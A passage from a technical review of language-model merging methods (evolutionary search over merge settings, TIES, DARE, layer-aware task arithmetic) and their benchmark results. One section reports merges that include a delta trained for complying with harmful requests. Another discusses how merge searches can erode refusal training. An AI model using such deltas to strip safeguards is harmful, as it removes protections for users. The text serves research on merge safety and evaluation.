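The researchers designed the method to set a weight and a density for every layer, and tried several ways of giving groups of layers their own values. The extra settings brought no notable improvement, which they attribute to the limited amount of search data. The model they report therefore uses six numbers, one weight and one density for each of its three parent models.

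### The Japanese mathematics model

To build a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese, Akiba and colleagues chose three models descended from Mistral-7B. Shisa Gamma 7B is an instruction-tuned version of a Japanese model that had continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens, so its delta combines a language delta with some chat training. WizardMath 7B and Abel 7B are English mathematics models, and each supplies a skill delta.

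The test was the Japanese part of MGSM, which contains translations of the first 250 problems in the GSM8K test set. For the search, the researchers translated the remaining 1,069 problems. They had first tried the GSM8K training set, but the mathematics models had already trained on it, so it couldn't measure accuracy properly. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and a language-identification program judged the reasoning to be in Japanese.

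The untuned merges in the table use settings from a popular online guide to mergekit. The last column averages scores on nine tests of general Japanese ability.

| Model | Parameters | Mathematics in Japanese (%) | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (the shared base) | 7B | 2.0 | 55.7 |
| Shisa Gamma | 7B | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 7B | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 7B | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| TIES, untuned | 7B | 4.4 | 63.7 |
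| DARE-TIES, untuned | 7B | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| DARE-TIES, evolved | 7B | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Layer order, evolved | 10B | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Evolved DARE-TIES, then layer order | 10B | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The evolved DARE-TIES merge solved 55 more problems than its best parent. With 250 problems, each score has a standard error of about three points, so chance can't explain the gap. A second search, which replaced WizardMath with an openly licensed mathematics model, produced a merge that scored 52.4%. The method also worked on two 13-billion-parameter models descended from Llama 2. They scored 13.2% and 8.0%, and their merge scored 31.2%.

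Part of the improvement comes from the language of the answers. WizardMath solves 83.2% of GSM8K in English, so its score of 18.4% here mainly reflects trouble with Japanese, including a tendency to reason in English. The merged model can use much more of that mathematical ability in Japanese, but its score of 52.0% is still far below WizardMath's English score.

The merge improved at mathematics without a general loss of Japanese. Its average on the nine Japanese tests was 4.4 points above Shisa Gamma's, but about half of that gain came from MGSM, which was used again here with different prompts. The reading comprehension score rose from 73.9 to 89.5, while the score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 72.1 to 65.7.

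### What the evolved settings suggest

The search gave the three parents similar weights, totalling nearly 2, but gave Shisa Gamma a much higher density than the mathematics models. Akiba and colleagues suggest that the long Japanese pretraining made Shisa Gamma's delta hard to prune. This agrees with the evidence that random dropping damages large deltas most. The search had no information about where the deltas came from, so its result is fairly independent evidence that a language delta needs a higher density than a skill delta.

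The sum of the weights is harder to interpret. Akiba and colleagues take it as a sign that amplifying the parents' contributions works better than averaging them. They later repeated the search with normalised weights, which presumably forces the sum to one. The mathematics score fell only from 52.0% to 50.0%, a difference of five problems, while the general Japanese score fell further, from 70.5 to 65.9. The larger sum may therefore have helped more with Japanese than with mathematics, but two runs of a random search are too few to tell.

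In the same series of experiments, the researchers tested how much a poor choice of parents matters by adding models unrelated to Japanese or mathematics, such as a German model and a biomedical one. The evolved merge scored between 46.8% and 48.4% with one to four of these models, and 40.8% with eight. The search could limit the damage from irrelevant parents but not remove it, even though a weight near zero would have excluded them.

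### What the comparison leaves open

The untuned and evolved DARE-TIES merges used the same parents and method, so the 17-point difference between them comes from the settings. But the untuned merge is a weak baseline because it used only one set of values, taken from a guide. A builder who tried a few dozen combinations by hand would probably have found something better. Akiba and colleagues don't report a random search with the same budget of 1,000 merges, so the experiment is stronger evidence for tuning than for evolution.

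The experiment also can't show that DARE or sign election contributed anything, because the evolved merge differs from the untuned TIES merge in both method and settings, and the comparison includes no tuned version of TIES or plain addition. The untuned scores don't reliably indicate which method is better. When Akiba and colleagues merged Shisa Gamma with the language part of LLaVA to answer questions about images in Japanese, untuned TIES scored 16.0 and untuned DARE-TIES 9.4, the reverse of their order in mathematics. The evolved DARE-TIES merge scored 19.7.

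The search used 1,069 problems with known answers, which gave the evolved merge another advantage over the untuned ones. Akiba and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned each parent on those problems. The best result, 43.2%, came from fine-tuning WizardMath with small add-on matrices, which also lowered its general Japanese score from 60.1 to 55.9. With about a thousand examples, searching over six numbers worked better than training. A larger set might reverse this, since training can make use of far more data than such a search can.

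### Searching over the order of layers

Akiba and colleagues ran a separate search over which layers the text passes through and in what order, leaving every layer's weights unchanged. The merged model might run the first layers of Abel, then some from Shisa Gamma, then return to Abel. This avoids interference within a weight because no deltas are added together, but a layer may receive inputs from a layer it was not trained with.

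There are far too many possible layer orders to try them all. Two models with 32 layers each provide 64 layers, and if each of 60 steps can use any of these layers or be skipped, there are $65^{60}$ possible paths, or about $10^{109}$. The researchers reduced this number by repeating all 64 layers in their original order three times and choosing only whether to include each of the 192 positions. That still leaves $2^{192}$ paths, about $6\times10^{57}$. They also rescaled the signal whenever it jumped between layers that weren't neighbours in the same model. They used CMA-ES to choose both the included positions and the scaling factors, with 128 candidates in each of 100 rounds, and held back 200 problems to decide which round's model to keep.

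Searching over layers gave weaker results than searching over weights. The best pair of original models, Abel followed by Shisa Gamma, reached 36.4% in mathematics but scored lower in general Japanese than either model alone. Applying the layer search to the evolved DARE-TIES merge and Shisa Gamma raised mathematics from 52.0% to 55.2%, a gain of eight problems that could be chance. It also lowered general Japanese from 70.5 to 66.2 and increased the model from 7 to 10 billion parameters, so every answer takes more compute.

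Rescaling the signal was essential. When the researchers removed it from the evolved model, performance fell by more than 20 percent. They report that rescaling doesn't work if one parent was fine-tuned for much longer, perhaps because its features have moved to different positions. It could also fail for parents with heavy continued pretraining.

In one 13-billion-parameter merge, the search skipped a layer of the mathematics model. Removing that layer from the original model, without merging, raised its score from 8% to 10%. Akiba and colleagues conclude that the search can help by removing harmful layers as well as by adding useful ones. They also found problems that the mathematics model solved in English and the merged model solved in Japanese.

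### Cutting the cost of the search

Scoring a merge takes much more computation than building one. In a search with 1,000 candidates and 1,069 problems, the models must generate over a million answers. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) estimate in *MERGE³* that the whole procedure would take more than a month on a single NVIDIA 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card.

Their method cuts the cost of scoring by a factor of about 50, mainly by testing each candidate on a small random sample of the problems, sometimes only 20. To make up for the missing problems, they use item response theory, which test designers developed for exams such as the SAT. It gives each problem $i$ a difficulty $\beta_i$ and a list of required abilities $\alpha_i$, and gives each model a list of abilities $\gamma$. The probability of a correct answer is

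$$P_i(\gamma)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_i^{\top}\gamma+\beta_i)}.$$

The problem values come from public records of how other models answered. Mencattini and colleagues run each parent once on the full set of problems to estimate its abilities, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. They then assume that a merge's abilities are a combination of its parents' abilities,

$$\gamma_{\text{merged}}=u_1\gamma_1+u_2\gamma_2,$$

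so each candidate's answers to the sample have to determine only the two numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$. If $S$ is the sample, $D$ the full set and $Y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the estimated accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}Y_i+\sum_{i\in D\setminus S}P_i(\gamma_{\text{merged}})\Big).$$

When 20 of 1,000 problems are sampled, 98% of this estimate comes from predictions. A second version gives the observed answers more influence. On six existing merged models, both versions came closer to the true accuracy than the plain score on the sample did.

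The assumption that a merge blends its parents' abilities is doubtful for merges that break. A merge that writes malformed text or answers in the wrong language isn't such a blend. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that interference can make abilities combine in other ways. They argue that this matters little because they care only about merges that improve on their parents, but the search still has to detect the failures.

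They merged English mathematics models with language-specific models, using 25 candidates in each of seven rounds. The merges beat both kinds of parent by 10 to 20% on translated GSM8K problems, while untuned merges often did worse than the parents. Their Japanese merge did worse than Akiba and colleagues' model, whose search had scored every candidate on the full set.

These gains may be slightly overstated. The test problems were the ones left over after sampling, but the parents' ability estimates came from the full set, so the search indirectly used some information about the test problems. To check whether the gains came merely from fitting the sample, Mencattini and colleagues merged an Italian model with itself and found no improvement. This check is weak evidence, because averaging two identical models gives the same model whatever the coefficients.

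The thesis *Model Merging* (2026) presents the same method. *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) describes the open-source library behind the experiments. The library builds merges with mergekit and lets users combine six merging methods, from linear merges to DARE-TIES, with 19 search algorithms, including CMA-ES. Users can also replace full scoring with the estimates that take less compute.

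A search can also save compute by testing fewer candidates. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far, uses it to predict the scores of untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction, and then tests the most promising settings. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which this method produced competitive merges with considerably fewer evaluations than evolution, particularly when the search covered only continuous coefficients. Merging a chat vector and a language delta with one coefficient each would involve such a search. *EvoGM* (2026) still uses evolution, but it draws candidates from a learned distribution instead of using fixed rules for random changes, and it reuses the best merges as parents in later rounds.

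### Predicting the merge method

*SimMerge* chooses a merge without scoring candidates. It trains a small network to predict whether a linear merge, TIES or SLERP (which averages two models along an arc) would work best for a pair of models. The network's inputs measure how similar the models are. Some, such as cosine similarity and distance, compare the weights, and others compare the models' outputs, internal features and attention patterns on a small set of unlabelled prompts.

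The training data came from 240 pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, all fine-tuned from the same base on code, mathematics, multilingual tasks or answering with retrieved documents. The linear merge was best for 96 pairs, SLERP for 88 and TIES for 56, so no method was reliable as a default. For each task, the researchers measured the performance gap between the specialist and the models with other specialities in the merge. Using the predicted best method for each merge closed 65.0% of this gap on average, compared with 41.8% for the best single method.

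The same network also chooses the order for merging three or four models. The order affects the result because TIES and SLERP combine two models at a time here. The network worked on a 111-billion-parameter base without retraining. This is evidence that similarity measures can guide a merge when several are used together, even though angles between deltas predicted little by themselves in tests by Cao and colleagues and by Dmonte and colleagues.

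SimMerge always mixes models in equal parts, so it doesn't replace a search for coefficients. Its network also needs training data, and scoring all three methods on 240 pairs means building and testing 720 merges. That makes sense for an organisation with many related models, but less so for someone adding one chat vector to one language model.

### Overfitting the fitness function

A search selects the candidate with the best measured score, and part of that candidate's lead may be luck. If 175 merges could each solve exactly half of all problems, and each answered 20 of them independently, the best would score about 79% on average. With 1,000 such merges and 1,069 problems, the best would score only about 55%. Real candidates answer the same problems and often make the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but a score from the search is still biased upwards. A fair estimate requires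 problems that were not used in the search.

Adding settings makes overfitting more likely, because the search has more ways to fit the peculiarities of its sample. With a few hundred problems to score merges on, one weight and one density per parent may therefore work better than separate values for each layer.

Held-out problems from the same benchmark can't reveal every kind of overfitting. Akiba and colleagues took both their search and test problems from GSM8K, so a merge could fit only that benchmark's style of question and still score well. Their general Japanese tests are a better check because the search never used those scores. The same concern applies to public leaderboards. Akiba and colleagues describe an experiment called Automerger that repeatedly merges random pairs of highly ranked models, and they predict that the resulting models will overfit the leaderboard's tests.

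A fitness function also has to test for every behaviour the builder wants to keep. Akiba and colleagues required the reasoning to be in Japanese. If they had checked only the final number, a merge that reasoned in English would have scored just as well. Checking the language of the reasoning could also have exposed the Simplified Chinese reasoning in Cheng and colleagues' smaller Cantonese merge.

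Mencattini and colleagues merged Italian, English, German and Dutch models by treating each language as a separate goal, which avoids having to choose weights for a combined score. Their algorithm searches for merges that no other candidate beats in one language without doing worse in another. Using 20 questions per language for the search, they improved on the accuracy of each language's own model on ARC, a set of school science questions: from 61% to 69% in Italian, 75% to 79% in English, 61% to 72% in German and 50% to 69% in Dutch.

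### Adding refusal to the search

A search that scores only mathematics ranks two merges equally if they solve the same number of problems, even if one refuses to explain how to build a weapon and the other complies. If a smaller chat vector improves the mathematics score, the search will shrink it, along with any refusal training it contains. A coefficient that has no effect on mathematics drifts at random from round to round.

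None of the searches described above included refusal or harmlessness in the fitness function, so they don't show how well that would work or how much mathematical ability the model would lose. Akiba and colleagues say their study doesn't cover alignment. Their model may refuse more or less often than its parents, but neither score in their main results would show this.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) offers a definition that a merge search could borrow, although it concerns evolutionary training in general. It defines safety degradation as a fall of more than $\delta$ in the average probability that a model refuses a set of harmful prompts, compared with the aligned model it started from. A merge search could use this as a limit:

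$$\text{maximise } A(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(x)\ge R_{\text{chat}}-\delta,$$

where $A(x)$ is accuracy in mathematics, $R(x)$ is the share of harmful prompts that the merge refuses, and $R_{\text{chat}}$ is the share that the original chat model refuses. Unlike a weighted sum, this doesn't let a gain in mathematics make up for a large loss of refusal.

Alongside the refusal score, the search needs to measure the share of harmless prompts that the merge answers, because a model that refuses everything would easily satisfy the limit. The prompts should also be in the language that the merge is meant to produce. A search that rewarded only answers in Chinese could have chosen Huang and colleagues' merge of Chinese-LLaMA with half the chat vector, even though it gave many unsafe answers.

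Small samples are a bigger problem for refusal than for mathematics, because even rare failures matter. A merge that refuses all 20 harmful prompts in a random sample could still comply with up to 14% of such prompts, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 prompts with no failures. These figures apply to one merge tested once, so a builder who picks the best of hundreds of candidates would need to test it again on new prompts.

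## Whether pruning and sign election beat plain addition

TIES and DARE add steps and settings to task arithmetic, so they are worth using only if they make better models from the same parent models. Valero and colleagues ran the comparison closest to adding a chat vector to a language model. They further trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 base models on Basque, Galician, Catalan or Spanish, then merged each one with the instruct version of the same model.

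### Instruct models and Iberian languages

The researchers compared four methods on the 8-billion-parameter models. They didn't run TIES by itself but combined its sign election with DARE and with Model Breadcrumbs, so the merges they label DARE are DARE-TIES merges. The table gives averages over the four languages, with each merge tested in its own language. The instruction scores come from IFEval, which sets requirements that a program can check, such as including a certain keyword. The translation scores are BLEU scores for translating into each language.

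| Method | Llama: instructions | Llama: multiple choice | Llama: translation | Qwen3: instructions | Qwen3: multiple choice | Qwen3: translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model, unmerged | 53.7 | 59.8 | 22.0 | 71.3 | 56.0 | 19.7 |
| Linear merge | 46.2 | 63.8 | 24.6 | 58.2 | 60.8 | 23.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 45.6 | 63.6 | 24.6 | 72.7 | 58.7 | 24.4 |
| DARE-TIES | 37.9 | 63.2 | 24.1 | 73.6 | 56.4 | 24.1 |
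| Breadcrumbs with sign election | 39.1 | 63.5 | 9.1 | 36.9 | 60.6 | 6.8 |

DARE-TIES scores much lower than task arithmetic on Llama and slightly higher on Qwen3, but a single language accounts for each gap. On Llama, the two methods' instruction scores differ by less than 0.3 points in Basque, Galician and Catalan, but in Spanish DARE-TIES scored 23.6 and task arithmetic 54.6. On Qwen3, DARE-TIES led by 5.1 points in Basque, and the scores were within a point of each other in the other languages. The methods gave nearly the same result in six of eight cases, as one would expect if DARE-TIES at a high drop rate is plain addition with noise. The Spanish merge could still translate and answer multiple-choice questions, so it kept its Spanish but lost its ability to follow instructions. An unlucky random selection might explain this, and a second merge with different random choices would have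 tested that with little compute.

The Breadcrumbs merges failed more often. On Llama, their BLEU scores were 0.2 in Galician and 0.4 in Catalan, so they could barely translate. On Qwen3, the same happened in Basque and Catalan. DARE-TIES also elects signs but didn't fail this way, so the likelier cause is that Breadcrumbs removes each delta's largest entries. The failed merges scored about as high as the others on multiple-choice tests, so studies that use only those tests can miss this kind of failure.

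On Qwen3, the models merged with task arithmetic followed instructions slightly better than the original instruct model in all four languages, by 0.2 to 3.1 points, and they translated better too. On Llama, the results varied widely by language. The instruction score rose from 40.2 to 50.7 in Basque, perhaps because the original model often misunderstood the Basque prompts, but it fell from 58.7 to 35.0 in Galician.

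In an earlier project, some of the same researchers trained a version of Llama on Basque text and instructions together. Task arithmetic scored higher than that model on instructions (50.7 against 46.8) but lower on multiple choice (61.5 against 61.8) and translation (13.6 against 15.0). Adding two deltas therefore came close to joint training, which a team must repeat whenever a better instruct model appears.

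### What the coefficients meant

The 14.5-point gap between the linear merge and task arithmetic on Qwen3 may come from how much of the chat vector each kept. Valero and colleagues define a linear merge as an average with weights that sum to one, but they report a best weight of 1 for the language model, which would leave nothing for the instruct model. Merging programs often divide the weights by their sum. A weight of 1 for each model would then give an equal average, which keeps only half of the chat vector and half of the language delta.

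Their merges of all four languages support this reading. The best weight was 0.25 per language, which after division gives the instruct model a half and each language an eighth. Going from one language to four should therefore barely affect instruction following but considerably weaken each language. The average instruction score fell only from 46.2 to 44.6 on Llama and from 58.2 to 57.8 on Qwen3. Llama's multiple-choice score in Basque rose from 49.3 before merging to 58.4 with the Basque model alone, but only to 51.7 with all four.

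The printed formula for task arithmetic measures the deltas from the base model, so the merge can keep the whole chat vector. The results fit that formula. If the deltas had been measured from the instruct model, adding the language model with coefficient $w$ would have left only $1-w$ of the chat vector, which is half at $w=0.5$, as in the equal average, and none at $w=1$. Either is hard to reconcile with Qwen3 merges that follow instructions better than the instruct model does. The comparison between linear merging and task arithmetic therefore mostly tests how strongly the deltas are applied. Full strength helped Qwen3 a lot and made little difference to Llama's average.

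Merging at full strength is also riskier. When Valero and colleagues raised the language coefficient, the linear merges changed gradually, but task arithmetic usually collapsed at 1.5 or above. Unlike an average, which always lies between its parents, a sum can move well past both. The researchers recommend coefficients from 0.5 to just below 1.

They also list the best merge, judged by multiple choice and translation, for each of 15 combinations of model and language, including the four-language merges. Linear merging was best in eight cases, task arithmetic in six, and DARE-TIES and Breadcrumbs in none. The remaining winner, for Basque on Llama, used nearswap, a method that mixes two models mainly where their weights are already close. Its multiple-choice scores in Galician, Catalan, Spanish and English match those of the unmerged Basque base model to two decimals. The merge may therefore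 have barely changed the base model, which the ranking would not have penalised because it left out instruction following.

### Merging many published models

People who merge models from Hugging Face often combine more than two, and nobody designed those models to be merged together. Hitit and colleagues tested this with four models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. For each, they collected 12 fine-tuned versions that others had published for purposes such as mathematics, finance, medicine, Italian and home automation. They merged 2 to 12 versions at a time, using 15 random selections for each number below 12 and the same selections for every method. They then measured accuracy on 16 benchmarks.

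The table shows how often a merged model beat the starting model, and the average change in accuracy in percentage points. Model Stock, the third method, averages the fine-tuned models and then moves the result back towards the starting model, moving it further when the deltas point in different directions.

| Versions merged | Task arithmetic | TIES | Model Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49%, −0.02 | 78%, +0.11 | 53%, +0.02 |
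| 4 | 88%, +0.50 | 85%, +0.14 | 77%, +0.06 |
| 6 | 100%, +0.74 | 87%, +0.18 | 82%, +0.09 |
| 8 | 100%, +0.87 | 85%, +0.17 | 82%, +0.10 |
| 10 | 100%, +0.93 | 80%, +0.17 | 80%, +0.11 |
| 12 | 100%, +1.02 | 75%, +0.13 | 100%, +0.13 |

Only task arithmetic improved steadily as the number of versions grew. The gains from averaging the versions were small, mostly under one point, but the individual versions scored on average 1.1 points below their starting model, and only a quarter of them beat it.

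The winning method in Hitit and colleagues' study amounted to a linear merge, which averages the published models. They used mergekit with normalisation, which divides the sum of the deltas by the sum of the coefficients. The effective coefficients then sum to one, so the reference model cancels out. When they turned normalisation off and added the deltas in full, accuracy fell quickly as the scale rose. The study supports averaging many models but not adding all their deltas at full strength.

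The paper also claims that task arithmetic beat the best individual version for three of the four starting models. The numbers behind this claim can't all be right, because the paper reports that 75% of the individual versions of Qwen3 4B outperform the best one. The comparison with the starting model doesn't have this problem.

The study is only indirect evidence about merges with a chat vector. The Llama deltas are measured from instruct models, so the chat vector is part of the reference model rather than one of the deltas. A Japanese Swallow model may be an exception, because its name suggests continued pretraining from the base model. If so, its delta from the instruct model would include the chat vector with a minus sign. The benchmarks are also mostly multiple choice and were run without the chat template, so they could have missed the kind of failure that Breadcrumbs had in Galician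 and Catalan.

### The low coefficient for TIES

An obvious objection is that Hitit and colleagues tested TIES with settings that gave it little chance of doing well. They used a density of 10% and a scaling factor of 0.1, but a factor of 1 for task arithmetic. With a factor as small as 0.1, the merged model stays close to the starting model whether or not the method works.

How strong the objection is depends on the number of parents. Suppose that the deltas are perpendicular and equally long, with independent, normally distributed entries, and that TIES averages only the entries that agree with the elected sign. For two deltas, the TIES merge then moves the weights about 13% as far as the plain average does. For twelve, it moves them about 60% as far. Averaging twelve perpendicular deltas shrinks them greatly, because they point in different directions, but in TIES most surviving entries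 have few others to average with and so stay near full size. (The paper's printed formula divides by the number of parents instead, which would make the TIES merges shorter still.)

The researchers chose the factor after merging all twelve versions of each model with scaling factors from 0.1 to 1.9 and several densities. TIES became less accurate as the factor rose and did badly at higher settings. They suggest that trimming removes the small entries that would otherwise cancel, while sign election makes the large remaining ones add up, even though the parents share no skill.

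The objection mostly holds for two parents. The researchers reused the factor from the twelve-parent merges, 0.1, which was the lowest value they tried. In the original TIES experiments, the best factor for two tasks was usually between 1.5 and 2. The best factor may therefore be even lower than 0.1 for twelve parents and much higher for two. TIES beat the starting model in 78% of two-parent merges, by 0.11 points on average, which mainly reflects how little it changed that model.

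Their tests at different densities give better evidence of which step lowers accuracy. Accuracy was highest when TIES kept either very few entries or nearly all of them, and lowest in between. The researchers say TIES behaves almost like task arithmetic when it keeps nearly all entries. TIES still elects signs at that density, so if they are right, sign election makes little difference here and heavier trimming explains most of the loss. They chose 10% for the main comparison to test a version of TIES that still prunes.

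More elaborate methods did worse in the same study. TSV-Merge and Iso-C treat each layer's delta as a matrix and use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions with a strength for each. TSV-Merge keeps only the strongest directions of each delta and makes the directions from different deltas perpendicular to one another. Iso-C adds the deltas and then gives all the directions of the sum equal strength. With twelve parents, TSV-Merge lost 2.4 points on average and Iso-C lost 5.4. Both moved the weights much further from the starting model than task arithmetic did, so they may have done worse as much because they changed the weights too much as because they chose poor directions.

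Hitit and colleagues suspected that unrelated parent models were the problem, so they merged three mathematics models, three medical models, and then all six together. With both TIES and task arithmetic, the merge of all six did about as well in each subject as the merge of that subject's three models. They conclude that specialists in clearly separate domains interfere very little. However, merges that stay near their starting model would also score similarly, so a comparison with the individual specialists would make the result more convincing.

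### A collapse in tool use

In *Souper-Model*, Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2026) report a much larger failure of TIES and DARE. They merged 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama that other teams had trained to call tools, which means writing requests to programs, such as a weather service, in exactly the right format. The main test was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and LongBench tests the use of long texts. The first three rows of the table are the parent models.

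| Model | Tool use | Instructions (IFEval) | MMLU-Pro | LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2 8B | 72.4 | 28.5 | 33.1 | 24.4 |
| ToolACE-2 8B | 68.7 | 67.8 | 34.1 | 30.9 |
| watt-tool 8B | 67.8 | 56.0 | 34.2 | 22.7 |
| TIES, density 20% | 43.8 | 48.8 | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| DARE-linear, density 30% | 44.4 | 49.7 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| DARE-TIES, density 50% | 43.4 | 47.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Weighted average | 76.5 | 64.0 | 38.9 | 24.7 |

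The TIES and DARE merges failed every task that required using tools over several turns of conversation. Maiti and colleagues attribute the failures to pruning, which may remove a few entries in the weight delta that the model needs.

A weakness of this explanation is that TIES, DARE-linear and DARE-TIES score within 2.5 points of one another on every test, even though they prune in different ways and at different densities, and only two of them elect signs. They more likely failed for a common reason. DARE-linear is plain addition on average, so it would fail if the coefficients were too large for three deltas. It would also fail if the deltas were measured from the base model, so that each one contained the chat vector, though TIES has some protection against that. A plain-addition merge with the same coefficients and reference model would have helped to separate these causes from pruning.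 Without one, the experiment shows that some merges with pruning can fail very badly, but not that pruning caused the failure.

Maiti and colleagues tuned the weighted average in steps of 0.1 and settled on weights of 0.7 for xLAM-2, 0.2 for ToolACE-2 and 0.1 for watt-tool. The search was very small, because only 36 combinations of three positive weights in steps of 0.1 sum to one. They chose both the parents and the weights by their scores on the leaderboard, which has no separate validation questions, so the tuned average's score of 76.5 is probably somewhat too high. Yet an equal average of selected parents scored 74.0, also above every parent, and neither selection nor luck can explain a lead of about 30 points over TIES. The tuned average also beat all its parents on MMLU-Pro, which they did not use in the search.

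### Shrinking the layers that resemble the chat vector

A merge can also weaken a delta in some layers and keep it strong in others, instead of pruning individual entries. In *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the chat vector to decide which layers to weaken. They merge skill models trained from the same chat model, and they suspect that skill training also reinforces instruction following. Adding several skill deltas would then reinforce it too much and make the merged model write worse.

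They measure each skill delta $s$ from the chat model, which avoids double counting, and add it to the chat model. To set the strength of the delta in each layer $\ell$, they compute

$$\cos(\tau^{\ell}+s^{\ell},\ \tau^{\ell}),$$

where $\tau^{\ell}+s^{\ell}$ is the difference between the skill model and the base model in that layer. They interpret a high value as a sign that the layer mainly serves instruction following. They then rank the $L$ layers from the most similar to the least and multiply the skill delta in each layer by its rank divided by $L$. In a model with 40 layers, the tenth most similar layer keeps a quarter of its delta. A gentler version uses the logarithm of the rank to base $L$, which would keep 62% in that layer. A third version deletes every layer above a chosen similarity and leaves the rest alone.

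The similarity can be high for a simpler reason. If the skill delta is perpendicular to the chat vector and $\rho$ times as long in that layer,

$$\cos(\tau^{\ell}+s^{\ell},\ \tau^{\ell})=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}.$$

This similarity is 0.995 for $\rho=0.1$ and 0.89 for $\rho=0.5$. A layer may therefore rank as similar just because skill training barely changed it, whatever the layer does. The method then works like trimming, except that it acts on whole layers and measures the skill delta relative to the chat vector. In one of Chen and colleagues' Llama experiments, about 90% of the layer vectors had a similarity above 0.95. If the deltas were perpendicular, the skill delta in those layers was less than a third as long as the chat vector.

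The method was tested on Gemma 2 9B with three deltas, one each for mathematics, code and complying with harmful requests. The third delta had a coefficient of 1.5, because it had too little effect at 0.5, and the other two had coefficients of 0.5. The table compares the results with those of merges where all three coefficients were 0.5. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

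| Method | Perplexity (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) | GSM8K | HumanEval | Perplexity (all 0.5) | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 11.88 | 82.4 | 61.6 | 10.35 | 84.3 | 64.6 |
| DARE | 12.32 | 80.5 | 63.4 | 10.38 | 82.9 | 64.6 |
| TIES | 15.77 | 78.7 | 59.8 | 10.40 | 83.2 | 65.9 |
| DARE-TIES | 16.99 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 10.41 | 83.1 | 65.2 |
| Layer-aware | 10.43 | 84.3 | 62.8 | 10.29 | 85.1 | 65.9 |

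With unequal coefficients, the layer-aware merge produced nearly normal text while the TIES merges got much worse, but the differences in perplexity almost vanished when the coefficients were equal. Raising one coefficient from 0.5 to 1.5 harmed TIES far more than it harmed task arithmetic, so the main finding is again about how strongly each delta is applied.

The layer-aware method also benefits from applying less of each delta, because its ranks reduce the coefficients to about half on average. It is therefore fairer to compare its results at a coefficient of 1 with those of task arithmetic at 0.5. In that comparison, task arithmetic is better on perplexity (10.35 against 11.05), GSM8K (84.3 against 82.7) and HumanEval (64.6 against 62.8). The layer-aware merge retained more of the third delta, scoring 2.6 out of 5 for harmful answers against 1.8. Weighting by layer may therefore have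 some advantage beyond reducing strength, but it is smaller than the main comparison suggests.

On Llama 3 8B, the layer-aware merge of all three deltas scored higher than task arithmetic on GSM8K (73.2 vs. 66.3) but lower on HumanEval (23.8 vs. 29.9). TIES and DARE slightly beat task arithmetic on both tests, and DARE-TIES had the highest HumanEval score, 35.4. On Gemma, adding TIES or DARE to the layer-aware method did not consistently improve results.

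Some of the Gemma figures may be unreliable. For the merge of only mathematics and code, the perplexities of DARE and TIES are identical to four decimals at coefficients of 0.5 and 1, although the other methods' perplexities differ. At least one pair is probably a copying mistake. The three-way figures in the table don't have this problem.

### Choosing and training the parents

Choosing better models to merge can matter more than choosing a better merging method. Maiti and colleagues look for categories within a benchmark whose scores are weakly correlated across models, then merge the best model from each. Across the models on the tool-use leaderboard, scores for different kinds of multi-turn task correlate almost perfectly, at 0.96 to 0.98, but scores for basic multi-turn tasks correlate at only 0.07 with scores for requests from real users.

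This can favour a model with a poor overall score. Of four 70-billion-parameter candidates, the method kept CoALM, which scored 54.5, and dropped Functionary, which scored 62.3. An equal average of all four scored 68.3, while an equal average of the three selected models scored 78.4. Tuning the weights raised this to 80.7, so selection added about 10 points and tuning about 2. But the best parent scored 78.6, so selection alone only brought the average up to that parent's level.

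Builders who train their own parent models have more control. They can start every parent from the same model and keep learning rates similar, since Yoshida and colleagues found that a tenfold difference made one delta long enough to spoil a merge. They can also freeze the embeddings, as Ahmed did, so that the language delta doesn't alter the chat markers. Hitit and colleagues call for merging-aware fine-tuning, which would deliberately encourage parents to specialise in complementary ways, but their experiments used finished models and so don't test it.

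### When each method helps

Plain addition to the shared base, with a separate coefficient for each delta, is the best starting point for combining one chat vector with one language delta. With only two deltas, there is no majority sign for TIES to elect, and DARE only adds noise to the sum. The main counterexample is the summarisation test by Ha Xuan and colleagues, where TIES clearly beat addition, though in small models without chat training. That result is a good reason to try TIES when addition produces poor text in a language with little training data.

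With a large collection of published models, averaging is safer than adding because the total strength of the deltas doesn't grow with the number of parents. Averaging also needs no reference model, which helps when model cards are vague about whether the parents come from a base or a chat model. If all the parents come from the same chat model, the average contains the chat vector exactly once. Any parent without chat training dilutes the chat vector, but a builder can then measure the deltas separately and restore the chat vector with its own coefficient.

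TIES is easier to justify when there are several distinct skills, deltas of similar length and no data for tuning. Yadav and colleagues found its default settings more reliable than those of task arithmetic under these conditions. If one delta is much longer than the rest, TIES is a risky default because the long delta determines the sign in most conflicts. Giving that delta a smaller coefficient is simpler and easier to check. DARE makes most sense for storing many small deltas in little space, or for reducing the damage when a builder has already decided to use TIES.

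The time available for tuning also matters. Trying four values for each of two coefficients takes 16 merges, and adding three densities for each delta raises this to 144. A builder who has time for only a few dozen merges will probably gain more from a finer search over coefficients than from searching over densities. With time for more merges, it is reasonable to search over densities too, provided that plain addition gets the same number of attempts.

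Most published comparisons don't control for strength, although this is easy to do. If $m$ is the merged delta from TIES or DARE-TIES, including its scaling factor, multiply the plain sum by

$$c=\frac{\|m\|}{\|\tau+\delta_{\text{lang}}\|}$$

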